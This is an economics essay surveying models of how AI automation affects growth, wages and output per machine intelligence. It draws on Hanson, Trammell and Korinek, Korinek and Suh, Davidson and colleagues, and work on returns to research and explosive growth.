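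Working hours and the choice of model also affect the count. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate how many agents could run on AI chips made with the high-speed memory that manufacturers ship from 2025 through 2027, counting each continuously running session as one agent. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a page of research summaries, puts the number at 33–171 million for the most capable models. These agents can work day and night, so they would supply as many hours as 140–700 million full-time employees. The same chips could run 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, which would supply as many hours as 8 billion employees. These figures don't adjust for how fast or how well the agents work.

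A machine that thinks faster than a human can be counted as more than one worker. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each at 50 times human thinking speed. Those copies would equal 50 million workers if speed is all that matters. The forecast sets human thinking speed at ten words a second. With Epoch AI's figure of 380 words a minute, or about six a second, the same copies would equal 79 million workers. Speed also affects how consumption per intelligence is measured. A machine running at 50 times human speed does 50 years of thinking in a calendar year, so its consumption per year of thought is a fiftieth of its consumption per calendar year.

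Ability is harder to convert into a number of workers. *Counting AGIs*, a forum post about the likely number of human-level AI systems, quotes the researcher Tom Davidson's projection that OpenAI could run 300,000 copies of GPT-4 in parallel, and that the number would rise tenfold with each new generation. But each copy of a newer model can also do more, so the amount of labour grows faster than the number of copies. One copy can count as several workers if its extra ability only saves time. But if it can solve problems that no number of ordinary workers could solve, it has no equivalent in workers, and Hanson's simple sum, L = H + U, no longer describes labour.

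A large AI system may do more useful research than several smaller ones with the same total computing power. Trammell and Korinek point out that human researchers have separate brains that can exchange information only slowly. Investment in AI can instead pay for larger, closely connected systems, which may suffer less from the diminishing returns of adding more researchers.

Consumption per intelligence can also be read as a standard of living, but only if it is calculated from the number of machines that have minds with interests of their own. A count of labour doesn't give that number. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, describes how clusters of chips often interweave the computations for many separate chat replies. Even if one such computation would be conscious when run alone, it is unclear what to conclude when the chips mix it with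 others.

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller 2026) counts AI systems with observable traits, such as agency, personality and intelligence, that make them natural candidates for moral consideration. This avoids having to settle which systems are conscious. The paper estimates their number first from how widely people might adopt them for different uses, and then from trends in chip production and efficiency. Such a count could grow much more slowly than machine labour if most of that labour came from systems without those traits. Consumption per digital mind could then rise even as consumption per unit of labour halved every two years.

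## Gradual automation, human-only jobs and the path of wages

In Hanson's simplest model, machine workers become worth building for every job at once. Real firms have automated one kind of work after another, and wages have mostly risen in the meantime. Hanson therefore made a second model in which machines take over job by job. Growth still speeds up greatly, and wages can still end up falling with the price of machines, but wages may rise for decades first.

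### The border job

The model ranks all jobs by the human advantage, a, which is the number of computers needed to match one person in that job. Output is a Cobb-Douglas function of all the jobs, so doing one job better makes every other job more valuable. A computer can therefore replace human work in its own job, but it makes human work in all the others more valuable. The same computers do both easy and hard jobs, so the model has no separate category of machine intelligence.

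Firms give a job to computers if enough of them to replace a worker cost less than the worker. Computers therefore do the jobs where the human advantage is small, and people do the rest. Between the two groups lies a border job, where both cost the same:

**human wage = a(b) × pay of one computer**

Here b is the share of jobs that computers do, and a(b) is the human advantage in the border job. If a computer has to earn $10,000 a year and a(b) is 5, the wage is $50,000. When computers get cheaper, the old border job becomes cheaper to automate, and the border moves to a job where people have a larger advantage.

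Suppose people and computers together have an exponent of ρ, which is 0.27 in Hanson's main example. People do a share 1 − b of the jobs, so the wage is also ρ(1 − b) times output per human. Setting the two expressions for the wage equal gives

(output per human) / (pay of one computer) = a(b) / (ρ(1 − b))

Hanson uses this to show how fast the border could move. Suppose the human advantage is three times as large in the job at the 75% mark as in the job at the 25% mark. Moving the border from the 25% mark to the 75% mark then triples a(b) and cuts people's share of jobs from 75% to 25%, so the right-hand side rises ninefold. If machine prices halve every two years, a computer's pay falls to a quarter of its starting level in four years. If output per human also grows 22% a year, it rises about 2.25-fold over the same period. Together these changes produce the ninefold rise (4 × 2.25), so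 computers go from doing a quarter of the jobs to doing three-quarters in four years.

Over those four years, the pay of a computer falls to a quarter of its initial level while the human advantage at the border triples, so wages fall by a quarter. Output per human more than doubles.

### Growth while the border moves

In the simplest model the exponents of labour and computers jump when machine workers arrive. In this one they change smoothly, with α = ρ(1 − b) and γ = ρb. When computers do about 7% of the jobs, α is 0.25 and γ is 0.02, as in the main example before machine intelligence. When they do all the jobs, γ is 0.27 and growth reaches the same 45%. Between these two points,

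growth of Y = (gA + αn + γd + ρb′) / (1 − β − γ)

where b′ is the yearly increase in the computers' share of jobs. The new term, ρb′, raises growth because investors have to buy computers for the newly automated jobs as well as for the old ones.

Hanson includes one more term, which slows growth when the human advantage at the border between human and computer jobs rises quickly. That term doesn't follow from the model's other equations if the human advantage in each job is fixed. People and computers do the border job at equal cost, so switching it to computers has no direct effect on output.

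The next table applies the formula to the main example. It assumes a constant interest rate and a human advantage that rises by the same percentage from each job to the next, tripling between the 25% and 75% marks.

| Share of jobs done by computers | Output growth | Wage growth |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 17% | −3% |
| 50% | 27% | −3% |
| 75% | 38% | −10% |
| Nearly 100% | 45% | −35% |

On these assumptions the border takes about 3.7 years to move from 25% to 75%, so 22% growth in output per human is a reasonable figure for Hanson's example. In reality, interest rates would rise with growth, which would slow the move somewhat.

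The number of computers grows at g + d plus the growth rate of b, so output per computer falls faster than the machine price while the border is moving. Over those 3.7 years b triples, growing about 30% a year on average, so output per computer falls at about 64% a year, nearly twice as fast as the machine price. Hanson concludes that consumption per intelligence must fall once machines outnumber people. But counting intelligences is harder here than in the simplest model, because a computer that equals one worker in one job may equal a hundredth of a worker in another.

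A third model by Hanson separates computer hardware from software, and raw human labour from education. Each job needs either labour with education or hardware with software, and only hardware gets cheaper quickly. There is again a single border job. The results for wages and population still hold because the model gives hardware the same weight in a job as raw labour, and software the same weight as education. If hardware had only half that weight and software took the rest, growth after full automation would be 25% instead of 45%. Falling software prices would raise that rate, and Hanson represents them as a gradual decline in the human advantage.

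### Why wages can rise first

If the interest rate is constant, a computer's pay falls at rate d, so wages grow at the growth rate of a(b) minus d. Wages rise as long as people's advantage in each newly automated job is much larger than in the last.

To match the main example, where wages rise 2.8% a year before machine intelligence, the human advantage at the border must grow 37.5% a year. After 40 years it would be about three million times as large. An example in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) makes such a wide range more plausible: a basic computer does a sum in one operation, while the brain probably uses the equivalent of billions.

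Wages start to fall when the remaining jobs are too similar in how hard they are for machines. If the human advantage has an upper limit, a(b) must eventually stop growing, and wages then fall about as fast as the machine price. Hanson allows that wages can keep rising if the advantage rises without limit, and fast enough, towards the last jobs.

How fast the human advantage must grow for wages to rise depends on the other growth rates. Suppose each halving of people's share of jobs multiplies the human advantage at the border by the same factor. With the numbers from the main example, that factor must exceed about 1.74 for wages to rise in the long run. If it is 2, wages eventually grow 4.4% a year, even though people do an ever smaller share of the jobs. Such growth requires jobs in which matching one person takes an unlimited number of computers. Because the brain has finite computing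 power, such jobs are unlikely unless customers insist on a human.

### Automation driven by rising wages

The border moves even if machines never get cheaper, because wages rise as output per human grows, and some jobs become too expensive to leave to people. In the four-year example, the ninefold change would have to come entirely from output per human, which would take 110 years at 2% a year. Wages would triple by then instead of falling by a quarter, because the human advantage at the border triples while the pay of a computer stays constant. The same amount of automation can therefore raise or lower wages, depending on whether more expensive labour or cheaper machines caused it.

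Trammell and Korinek trace the idea that high wages encourage automation back at least to a 1962 work by Habakkuk, and credit Hanson and a later paper by Sasaki with applying it to machines that can do all work. In their own version, capital can serve as either equipment or robots, and a robot always costs the same amount of output. At first, firms have so little equipment per worker that adding equipment is the better investment. As the economy grows, equipment becomes plentiful and wages rise. If equipment has an exponent of one-third in the production function, robots become worth building once equipment per worker exceeds half the cost of a robot that replaces one worker. If that robot costs $1 million, the threshold is $500,000 per worker.

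After that, further saving no longer raises wages, since it can add machine workers as easily as equipment. Trammell and Korinek conclude that steering technology permanently away from full automation would be hard, because the reward for automating grows with wages. Their argument assumes that machines able to do all work are possible at some finite cost, so it doesn't apply to jobs that customers will only hire people to do.

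### Jobs only people can do

Hanson considers such jobs in a variation of the simplest model. Some customers may value being served by a real person, perhaps for the status it gives them. If human-only jobs have an exponent of 0.05 and machines do everything else, γ is 0.22 and growth is

g = (0.01 + 0.05 × 0.015 + 0.22 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.22) = 31%

Output then doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. The effect on wages is much larger. Machines can't add to the supply of people, so the wage is 0.05 times output per human and rises at the same rate.

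The next table varies the exponent of human-only jobs. The last column shows how long wages take to return to their previous level if people's exponent drops from 0.25 to the new value all at once.

| Exponent of human-only jobs | Output growth | Doubling time | Wage growth | Time to regain old wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 21% | 39 months | 20% | 4.6 years |
| 0.05 | 31% | 27 months | 30% | 5.4 years |
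| 0.01 | 42% | 20 months | 40% | 8 years |
| 0 | 45% | 18 months | −35% | never |

Even a tiny exponent eventually reverses the fall in wages if it stays constant. For it to stay constant, people must keep spending the same fraction of their rapidly growing income on human services, however cheap and good the alternatives become.

Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) sets out the case for this and then argues against it. The case rests on how quickly people tire of machine-made goods. Suppose a person's satisfaction from K units of machine-made goods and L units of human services is

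10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human services only one. But if L stays at 1 while K grows, extra machine-made goods soon add almost nothing, so their price falls sharply. The share of spending that goes to human services rises from 9% when K is 1 to 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10.

Forethought doubts that this would happen, partly because other things would also stay scarce, such as natural beaches and historical artefacts. Demand for some machine-made goods may also stay strong as they become plentiful. Armies need more equipment whenever their rivals have more. Human services also take up customers' time. A rich person may refuse a free ride with a human driver if a self-driving car is more pleasant, just as few people would now choose a free ride on a slow horse. Current spending also gives little reason to expect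 a large human share. Wages in arts, entertainment and recreation are less than 0.6% of US output, though human-only jobs could also include childcare, religious services and other work.

By contrast, Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that as machines make other goods abundant, spending would move to a "relational sector" in which the human provider is part of what the customer pays for. The argument relies on a desire for exclusivity and status, which more production cannot satisfy. Trammell and Korinek leave the question open, noting that real spending on horses and sailboats has fluctuated but not approached zero since motors replaced them.

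Wages could rise even if the human share of income shrank. In the main example, output per human grows about 43% a year once machines do nearly everything, so wages would rise unless the human share shrank fast enough to offset that growth. Forethought also thinks wages could rise while labour's share approaches zero.

### A race between automation and capital

In Hanson's models, wages fall because machines keep getting cheaper. In the model by Korinek and Suh, wages can collapse even though the cost of capital never changes. The model divides work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. Machines can do every task below a certain threshold and none above it, and the threshold rises over time. Below it, one unit of capital does as much as one worker. Tasks also complement each other more strongly than in a Cobb-Douglas function.

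People are well paid as long as there is more capital per automated task than labour per human task. With ten units of capital per worker, this holds until machines can do 10/11 of all tasks. After that, so few tasks are left for people that some workers are better employed in automated tasks, where they earn only as much as a unit of capital. Wages can therefore collapse before automation is complete. More capital delays the collapse because it puts more machines on each automated task, which keeps human work scarce by comparison.

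In the numerical version, machines start with 61% of the tasks and there are 4.6 units of capital per worker. The wage falls 64%, from about 1.40 at the start to 0.5 once labour is no longer scarce. Capital can grow by at most about 18% a year in the long run, given how much people are willing to save.

The long-run path of wages depends on what fraction of the remaining human tasks machines take over each year:

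- At up to 9% a year, wages grow at twice the rate of automation. Capital is plentiful, so automating faster helps workers.
- Between 9% and 18%, capital cannot keep up and faster automation slows wage growth. Wages grow 12% a year if automation runs at 12%, but only 6% if it runs at 15%.
- Above 18%, wages fall to 0.5 and stay there.

This assumes that there is no hardest task, so people always have something left to do. Wages can then rise forever even as people's share of tasks keeps shrinking, provided the distribution of tasks has a thick enough tail of very difficult ones. If there is a hardest task, machines eventually automate it and wages collapse, however much people save. Korinek and Suh simulate both possibilities and a mixture of the two. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task people can.

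| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of remaining human tasks a year, without end | Rise about 2% a year for ever |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail left over | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

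Output grows about 2% a year under business as usual and eventually 18% a year in the two AGI scenarios. In the last scenario, wages recover because people keep saving. Once there is enough capital for the newly automated tasks, labour in the remaining tasks becomes scarce again.

The prediction that wages rise forever is fragile. When Korinek and Suh give a fixed resource such as minerals a 10% share of output, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peak after about ten years, and labour stops being scarce after 25. The fixed resource reduces the return on additional capital, so automation eventually outpaces capital accumulation. Hanson's assumption of diminishing returns also works against an endless rise in wages.

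The size of the collapse is also uncertain. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, argues that present-day data cannot show where wages would settle after full automation, and the later survey by Trammell and Korinek repeats the caveat. Hanson's human advantage illustrates one reason. Suppose that in the tasks people do today, a machine equal to one worker took four units of capital instead of one. Today's economy would look the same, because machines can't do those tasks yet. After full automation, however, the wage would fall by only 26%, to 1.03 instead of 0.5, and growth would be 6% a year instead of 18%.

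Trammell argues that, with constant returns to scale, the arrival of robots is like an increase in population, which leaves wages unchanged once other capital has caught up. Robots reliably lower wages if returns diminish and robots are close enough substitutes for people. Both conditions hold in Hanson's model. Even with constant returns, wages can fall if technology improves robots much faster than the tools people use, because investors then move capital from tools to robots.

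Several extensions of Korinek and Suh's model change who gains and when. If workers differ in the hardest task they can do, a shrinking group at the top earns ever more while everyone else's pay drops to the return on capital. If a new set of tasks needs specialised computers, wages fall while firms accumulate them, then rise again once the computers do all those tasks and the displaced workers have moved elsewhere. Society can also reserve some jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests. To maximise wage growth, a government would limit automation to 9% of remaining tasks a year. In the baseline AGI scenario, this limit starts to slow automation after year 14. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually loses almost all the output it could have produced.

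These models take the pace of automation as given. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, derive it from the data that firms collect as they carry out each task, which AI systems then learn from. As in Hanson's model, firms use whichever of labour and capital is cheaper for a task, so the border between human and machine tasks again moves. If the economy eventually automates every task, wages rise and then level off. Workers "train their replacements" because the more the economy needs a task that machines do badly, the more of it people perform, and the more data they generate for automating it.

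The last tasks take a long time to automate, however. With a fixed stock of capital, Farboodi and colleagues find that the human share of tasks eventually shrinks as a power of time. If the share were proportional to 1/t, for example, it would take ten more years to halve after year 10, but a hundred more after year 100. Machines could do the remaining tasks, but for a long time people do them more cheaply. When people can save and add to the capital stock, growth becomes explosive, but wages still stagnate in the long run.

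## When technology responds to production and research

In his main model, Hanson takes the pace of technological progress as given. If technology instead responds to production experience or research, growth can become explosive. Output per intelligence may then fall faster than before or start to rise, depending on which technology improves.

### Learning by doing

In a variation of the simplest model, Hanson lets technology improve with experience. General technology is proportional to cumulative output raised to the power φ. The price of computers is proportional to cumulative computer use, in computer-years, raised to the power −ψ. With φ at 0.232 and ψ at 0.889, the values that fit Hanson's main example, doubling cumulative output improves general technology by 17%, and doubling cumulative computer use cuts computer prices by 46%.

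During steady growth, a running total grows at the same rate as the quantity that adds to it. General technology therefore improves at φg. The number of computers grows at g + d, as in the main model, so the machine price falls at

d = ψ(g + d)

Solving for d gives

d = g × ψ / (1 − ψ)

Dividing by 1 − ψ accounts for the feedback in which cheaper computers lead investors to buy more of them, which adds experience and cuts the price again. The paper prints d = ψg at this step instead, which must be a slip, because its final formula follows only from the version above. With output growing 4.3% a year, the printed formula would make machine prices halve every 18 years instead of every two.

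Putting both rates into the production function gives

g = φg + αn + βg + γg / (1 − ψ)

and collecting the terms in g gives

**g = αn / (1 − β − φ − γ/(1 − ψ))**

Here α is the exponent of work that only people do, and γ is the exponent of everything that computers do. Human population growth is now the only source of growth from outside the model, and learning and investment multiply its effect.

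The next table moves a little of the work from people to machines and keeps everything else the same.

| Exponent of human work | Exponent of machines | Denominator | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.250 | 0.020 | 0.087 | 4.3% | 16 years |
| 0.245 | 0.025 | 0.042 | 8.8% | 8 years |
| 0.241 | 0.029 | 0.006 | 64% | 13 months |
| 0.240 | 0.030 | −0.003 | no steady rate | none |

If technology were set outside the model, reducing the human exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 would shorten the doubling time only from 16 years to 14. Learning strengthens the effect by multiplying the machine exponent by 1/(1 − ψ), or about nine. Moving 0.01 of the exponent from people to machines therefore subtracts 0.09 from a denominator that starts at 0.087. The denominator reaches zero when machines have taken over about 4% of human work. Beyond that point, no constant growth rate satisfies the equations,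 and growth keeps accelerating.

This close to the threshold, rounding changes the result. With φ and ψ rounded to 0.23 and 0.89, as printed in the paper, the 13 months become nearly 15.

A more serious weakness is that Hanson attributes all progress to experience. Some of it surely has other causes, such as scientific research that would have gone ahead anyway. In the next table, only part of the progress in each technology comes from experience, and the rest continues at a fixed rate. Every row starts from 4.3% growth.

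| Share of progress due to learning | Human work that machines can take over before steady growth ends | Doubling time with human exponent at 0.241 | Doubling time after full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | all | 13.8 years | 1.5 years |
| A quarter | all | 13.5 years | 0.7 years |
| Half | 77% | 13.0 years | no steady rate |
| Three-quarters | 35% | 12.1 years | no steady rate |
| All | 4% | 1.1 years | no steady rate |

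A little automation has a dramatic effect only if learning explains nearly all progress. The prediction for full automation depends much less on learning's share. With full automation, growth becomes explosive if learning accounts for about two-fifths of progress or more, and even if it accounts for only a quarter, growth is more than twice the rate in Hanson's main model.

### Learning and output per intelligence

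With ψ at 0.889, machine prices fall about eight times as fast as output grows. Once machines greatly outnumber people, output per intelligence falls at the same rate as machine prices. Each time output doubles, the number of machines rises about 530-fold, so output per intelligence drops to about 1/260 of its previous level.

In the 13-month case, output per intelligence halves every seven weeks. But human wages rise 63% a year, because the work that only people can do still earns 24% of total output, which is growing rapidly. Income per intelligence and income per person therefore diverge much faster than in the main model.

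The ratio of eight to one applies only to steady growth. When growth accelerates, rising interest rates slow the fall in output per intelligence. If all jobs are automated and investors behave as in the main model, the equations imply that each doubling of output cuts output per intelligence by only slightly more than half.

### Research done by machines

Learning by doing makes progress a by-product of other work. In semi-endogenous models, progress comes from researchers. Trammell and Korinek use a version in which, with the letters changed to avoid a clash with Hanson's,

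gA is proportional to R^λ × A^(−θ)

R is research effort, λ is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work, and θ measures how fast discoveries become harder as technology advances. The ratio q = λ/θ measures the returns to research. In the long run, each doubling of research effort multiplies technology by 2^q. If research effort grows 3% a year and q is one-third, technology improves 1% a year.

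Suppose machines can do research but production still needs people. Output is then roughly proportional to technology times the number of people, and the stock of machine researchers grows in line with output. Doubling technology doubles research effort but also makes further discoveries harder. Growth becomes explosive only if q is greater than one.

If machines can do production work too, better technology also pays for more machine workers and equipment. Let k be the sum of the exponents of everything that investors can add. Growth is then explosive if

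**q + k > 1**

Erdil and Besiroglu derive the same condition and put q at 0.32 for the United States economy, so any k above 0.68 satisfies it. The next table shows what happens when technology doubles, using that value of q and assuming that researchers never duplicate each other's work.

| What machines can do | k | Research effort | Difficulty of discoveries | Growth rate of technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
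| Research, while people limit production | 0 | × 2 | × 8.7 | × 0.23 |
| Research, with Hanson's exponents for capital and ordinary computers | 0.52 | × 4.2 | × 8.7 | × 0.49 |
| Research and all production | 0.77 | × 20 | × 8.7 | × 2.3 |

In the last row, growth is explosive despite Hanson's strongly diminishing returns, even if machine prices have stopped falling. The first two rows show that automating research alone may not be enough, because the extra research is too small to offset the greater difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress therefore slows unless the population grows. In the first row, a growing population can sustain steady progress, but automation raises the rate of progress only from about a third of the population growth rate to half of it.

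Automating research alone could still cause a large temporary boom. Trammell and Korinek calculate that Nvidia's chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain. This computing capacity has doubled roughly every ten months. Information-processing equipment accounts for less than 2% of US output, so spending on it has room to grow. In the case where people limit production, a permanent tenfold increase in the share of output that goes to machine research would eventually make technology about three times as advanced, before growth slowed again. That might be enough to develop machines that can do production work, which could make the acceleration permanent.

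### How much more research achieves

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimated q for the whole economy. In their best-known example, computer chips, doubling a chip's density took more than 18 times as many researchers by the time of the study as it had in the early 1970s.

Discoveries in chip research became much harder to find, yet the estimated returns to that research are unusually high. Research staff grew 18-fold, or about four doublings, while chip density doubled around 20 times in four decades if it doubled every two years. Each doubling of staff therefore went with nearly five doublings of density.

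*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects earlier estimates for AI software and adds a new one, based mainly on how fast the computing power needed to run a given task has fallen.

| Field | Returns to research (q) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | about 0.33 | Trammell and Korinek |
| Computer chips | about 5 | Trammell and Korinek |
| Chess programs | 0.83 (0.53–1.12) | Tadepalli |
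| Computer vision | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) | Tadepalli |
| Language models | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) | Tadepalli |
| AI on a fixed set of tasks | 1.07 (0.45–2.52) | Tadepalli |

The estimates for software lie on both sides of one, the threshold for explosive progress when AI does all software research and the number of chips stays constant. They may all be too high, because they divide software progress by the growth in research staff alone, though companies were also buying more and more computing power for experiments. The estimate for chips may also be too high, if chip makers benefited from advances in other industries.

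In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) try to correct for some of these problems. They start from returns of 5 for chip technology. If human thinking supplies only 60% of the inputs to chip research, returns to thinking alone are about 3. They double this figure because better chips also make it possible to train more capable AI, then reduce it to about 4 because researchers have already made the easiest improvements. Leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles, they put the probability that software research alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50%, compared with 65% for chip technology and 80% for robots that build chip factories.

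The economy-wide figure may also be too low for machine researchers. As research expanded, it drew in people of lower average ability, whereas an AI company can run many copies of its best system. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Ekerdt and Wu that q would be about three-fifths without this decline in ability. That is still below one, but it lowers the k required for explosive growth from about two-thirds to two-fifths. Hanson's exponents for capital and ordinary computers exceed two-fifths, so automating research alone would be enough for explosive growth in the second row of the earlier table.

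History offers some support for the idea that growth accelerates when the number of workers responds to output. The world's population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people could farm more land and invent better ways of farming. In semi-endogenous models, growth stopped accelerating because population stopped rising with income. Erdil and Besiroglu think these models fit the historical record fairly well, but they acknowledge the rival view that institutions drive growth, as well as doubts about the early data.

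### Linked feedback loops

A single value of q leaves out how progress in one field helps another. Better chips run more AI researchers, who can improve software, which lets each chip run still more researchers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these links as a network of research sectors and includes an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth is explosive if the loops together overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

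Whether growth is explosive depends on a matrix of feedback strengths, in which each entry gives the percentage by which a 1% improvement in one technology or input speeds up the accumulation of another. Growth is explosive if the matrix's largest eigenvalue exceeds one. This means that some combination of improvements speeds up the accumulation of each technology or input by a larger percentage than that technology or input improved.

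The feedback loops in different fields add together. Suppose software and chip research both use AI researchers, whose number is proportional to software efficiency times chip quality. If AI does all the research, growth is explosive when the two fields' values of q sum to more than one. If AI does only part of the research in a field, that field's q is multiplied by AI's share of the work. With a q of 0.9 for software, automating software research alone would not be enough. But if AI also did 5% of chip research, with a q of 5, the total would be 0.9 + 0.05 × 5, or 1.15, and growth would be explosive.

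This helps explain the result of Davidson and colleagues' main simulation, which they calibrated to trends in AI progress. Fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors produces a singularity, meaning that the model's output becomes infinite, within six years. No real economy could reach that point, so the result shows how quickly the assumed feedback would push growth beyond anything for which there is evidence. Davidson and colleagues find that tasks AI cannot yet do don't prevent this outcome, as long as automation advances fast enough.

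Tadepalli examines that last condition for software research alone, with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. AI must quickly take over the remaining human research tasks while also becoming more efficient, so that the same chips do more research. Greater efficiency works like population growth for AI researchers. Without it, automation only spreads the same computing power across more tasks. The tasks that still need humans will also slow the research as a whole unless AI gains the ability to do them.

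Tadepalli measures the spread of automation using METR's estimates of the longest tasks AI can complete, where a task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. Each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the research work left to people. At this pace, the returns from greater capability are 3.45, well above the required value of one, while the returns from efficiency are only 1.07. Both exceed one in 49% of simulations that vary the inputs over the range of published evidence, though Tadepalli warns against treating that figure as a probability. The more robust result is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations.

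In a separate calibration, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts the threshold at a 15% rise in research productivity for each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities. Recent experience suggests a rise of about 9%, though the effect is growing.

A real acceleration could also end early. Suppose an AI system relies on two processes, each of which uses half of its computing power, and AI research can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power, the whole system would only double in efficiency. A process that already runs at 50% of its theoretical maximum can also at most double its efficiency. Progress could therefore come in spurts, each ending when the part that AI improves is no longer the main use of computing power.

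Even lasting acceleration in AI research might do little for total output. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that the rest of the economy needs. Computers can check quickly whether a program runs faster, so AI may learn to optimise software long before it can manage a hospital or a building site. The model by Davidson and colleagues forecasts explosive output growth because it also includes automation outside software and the research funding that higher output provides.

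### Automated science without a singularity

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a very different result. Machines can do all the essential work in both production and science, but growth settles at a constant rate. Restrepo assumes that researchers don't duplicate each other's work, so in the notation above

growth of Y = (growth of compute) × (1 + q)

The 1 in the brackets comes from using more compute in production, and the q comes from using more of it in science. If compute doubles every two years and q is one-third, output grows 46% a year. This is very close to Hanson's 45%, although the two models get there in different ways.

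Restrepo finds no singularity because he assumes that compute grows at a fixed rate set outside the model. This assumption accounts for most of the disagreement with Davidson and colleagues. If people spent a constant share of output on compute and its price didn't rise, compute would grow at least as fast as output. But in Restrepo's formula, output always grows faster than compute. No constant growth rate satisfies both conditions, so letting people reinvest in compute would make growth accelerate.

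Which model is better therefore depends on whether chip factories and power supplies can expand as fast as the economy. If they can't, Restrepo's formula is the better guide, and it still gives growth more than ten times as fast as today's. Restrepo assumes a fixed rate of expansion, so the result doesn't show that such a limit exists.

In the model, the best long-run split of compute between science and production gives science 24%, if q is one-third, compute doubles every two years, and people are as patient as in Hanson's example. An economy that has fallen behind in science should start with a higher share for science, because discoveries make all later production more effective.

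### Serial experiments and short-lived monopolies

Adding researchers may not speed up some research. Suppose each discovery raises productivity by 1%, depends on the one before, and requires a six-month experiment. Productivity can then grow by at most about 2% a year. Trammell and Korinek discuss models with such a ceiling, in which automating research only moves growth closer to it. The evidence on q can't rule this out, because Bloom and colleagues estimate only the ratio of λ to θ. The ratio could be one-third whether both are large or both are near zero. If both are near zero, extra researchers add almost nothing to the growth rate.

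The ceiling might rise as technology improves, for example if faster computers let researchers replace slow experiments with simulations. But simulations and AI experiments need compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and experiments used the rest. If experiments are essential and the supply of chips is fixed, millions of additional AI researchers would mostly wait for compute. An attempt to measure how easily researchers can replace experimental compute was inconclusive.

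Research may also need information that only a working economy can provide. Recent AI systems learned from text on the internet, and further progress may require data on what people learn in their jobs. Trammell and Korinek point out that progress would then depend on the growth of output, even if virtual researchers were plentiful. This is a form of learning by doing, but one that limits research instead of providing free improvements.

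Growth may also be limited by the profits that pay for inventions. An inventor earns extra profit only until someone else invents something better. A firm won't pay for an invention that costs two years of that profit if it expects a rival to replace the invention within a year. Faster research shortens every inventor's monopoly, so firms may invest less even when they could easily discover more. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by Aghion and colleagues in which partly automating research reduces growth. Inventions in that model have two stages, and AI speeds up only one. This shortens the monopoly of firms that invest in the other stage, so they cut back. This limit is weaker where AI also makes inventions much cheaper, or where governments pay for research directly.

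Economists also disagree about whether AI makes new ideas easier to find. Many inventions combine existing ideas, and Trammell and Korinek cite work suggesting that AI could consider much larger combinations than a human brain can. By contrast, *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) models firms that choose how different the ideas they combine are. In its simulations, automation makes ideas easier to combine but also leads firms to choose more similar ones. Beyond a certain level of automation, the second effect outweighs the first, and knowledge grows more slowly. Such a slowdown is possible, but its size depends on how much AI helps firms combine very different ideas, which nobody has measured well.

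### Cheaper machines or better technology for everyone

Technology that responds to production and research can raise or lower output per intelligence, depending on which technology improves. In Hanson's model, better general technology raises output per intelligence only if it also raises interest rates, which happens when growth accelerates. If growth sped up from 4.3% to 45% while machine prices stayed constant, output per intelligence would rise more than sevenfold.

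Much AI research has the opposite effect because it makes machine labour cheaper. An algorithm that needs half as much computing power lets the same chips do twice the work. In Tadepalli's central case, efficiency rises at a continuous rate of 92%, or 2.5-fold a year. If machines do nearly all the work while chips, other capital and general technology stay the same, an α of 0.25 means that the additional labour raises output by only 26%. Output per intelligence therefore halves in a year. Each chip earns its owner 26% more.

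Progress in the rest of science could offset this fall. If ordinary capital grows in line with output, general technology has to improve by 23% a year to keep output per intelligence constant. In Hanson's example it improves by only 1% a year, but research effort in every field might also grow 2.5-fold a year if AI did the research.

| Returns to research (q) | Long-run growth of general technology | Growth of output per intelligence |
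|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 18% | −9% |
| 0.25 | 23% | 0% |
| 0.32 | 29% | 13% |

Output per intelligence therefore rises if q exceeds 0.25, which is one minus the sum of the exponents of labour and ordinary capital. Additional workers lower each other's output by sharing inputs that haven't grown, and raise it by making discoveries. The discoveries have the larger effect only if there are increasing returns to scale once research is included. The economy-wide estimate of q is only just high enough for this. The calculation holds the number of chips constant. If investors could add chips freely, they would do so until the rise in pay had disappeared.

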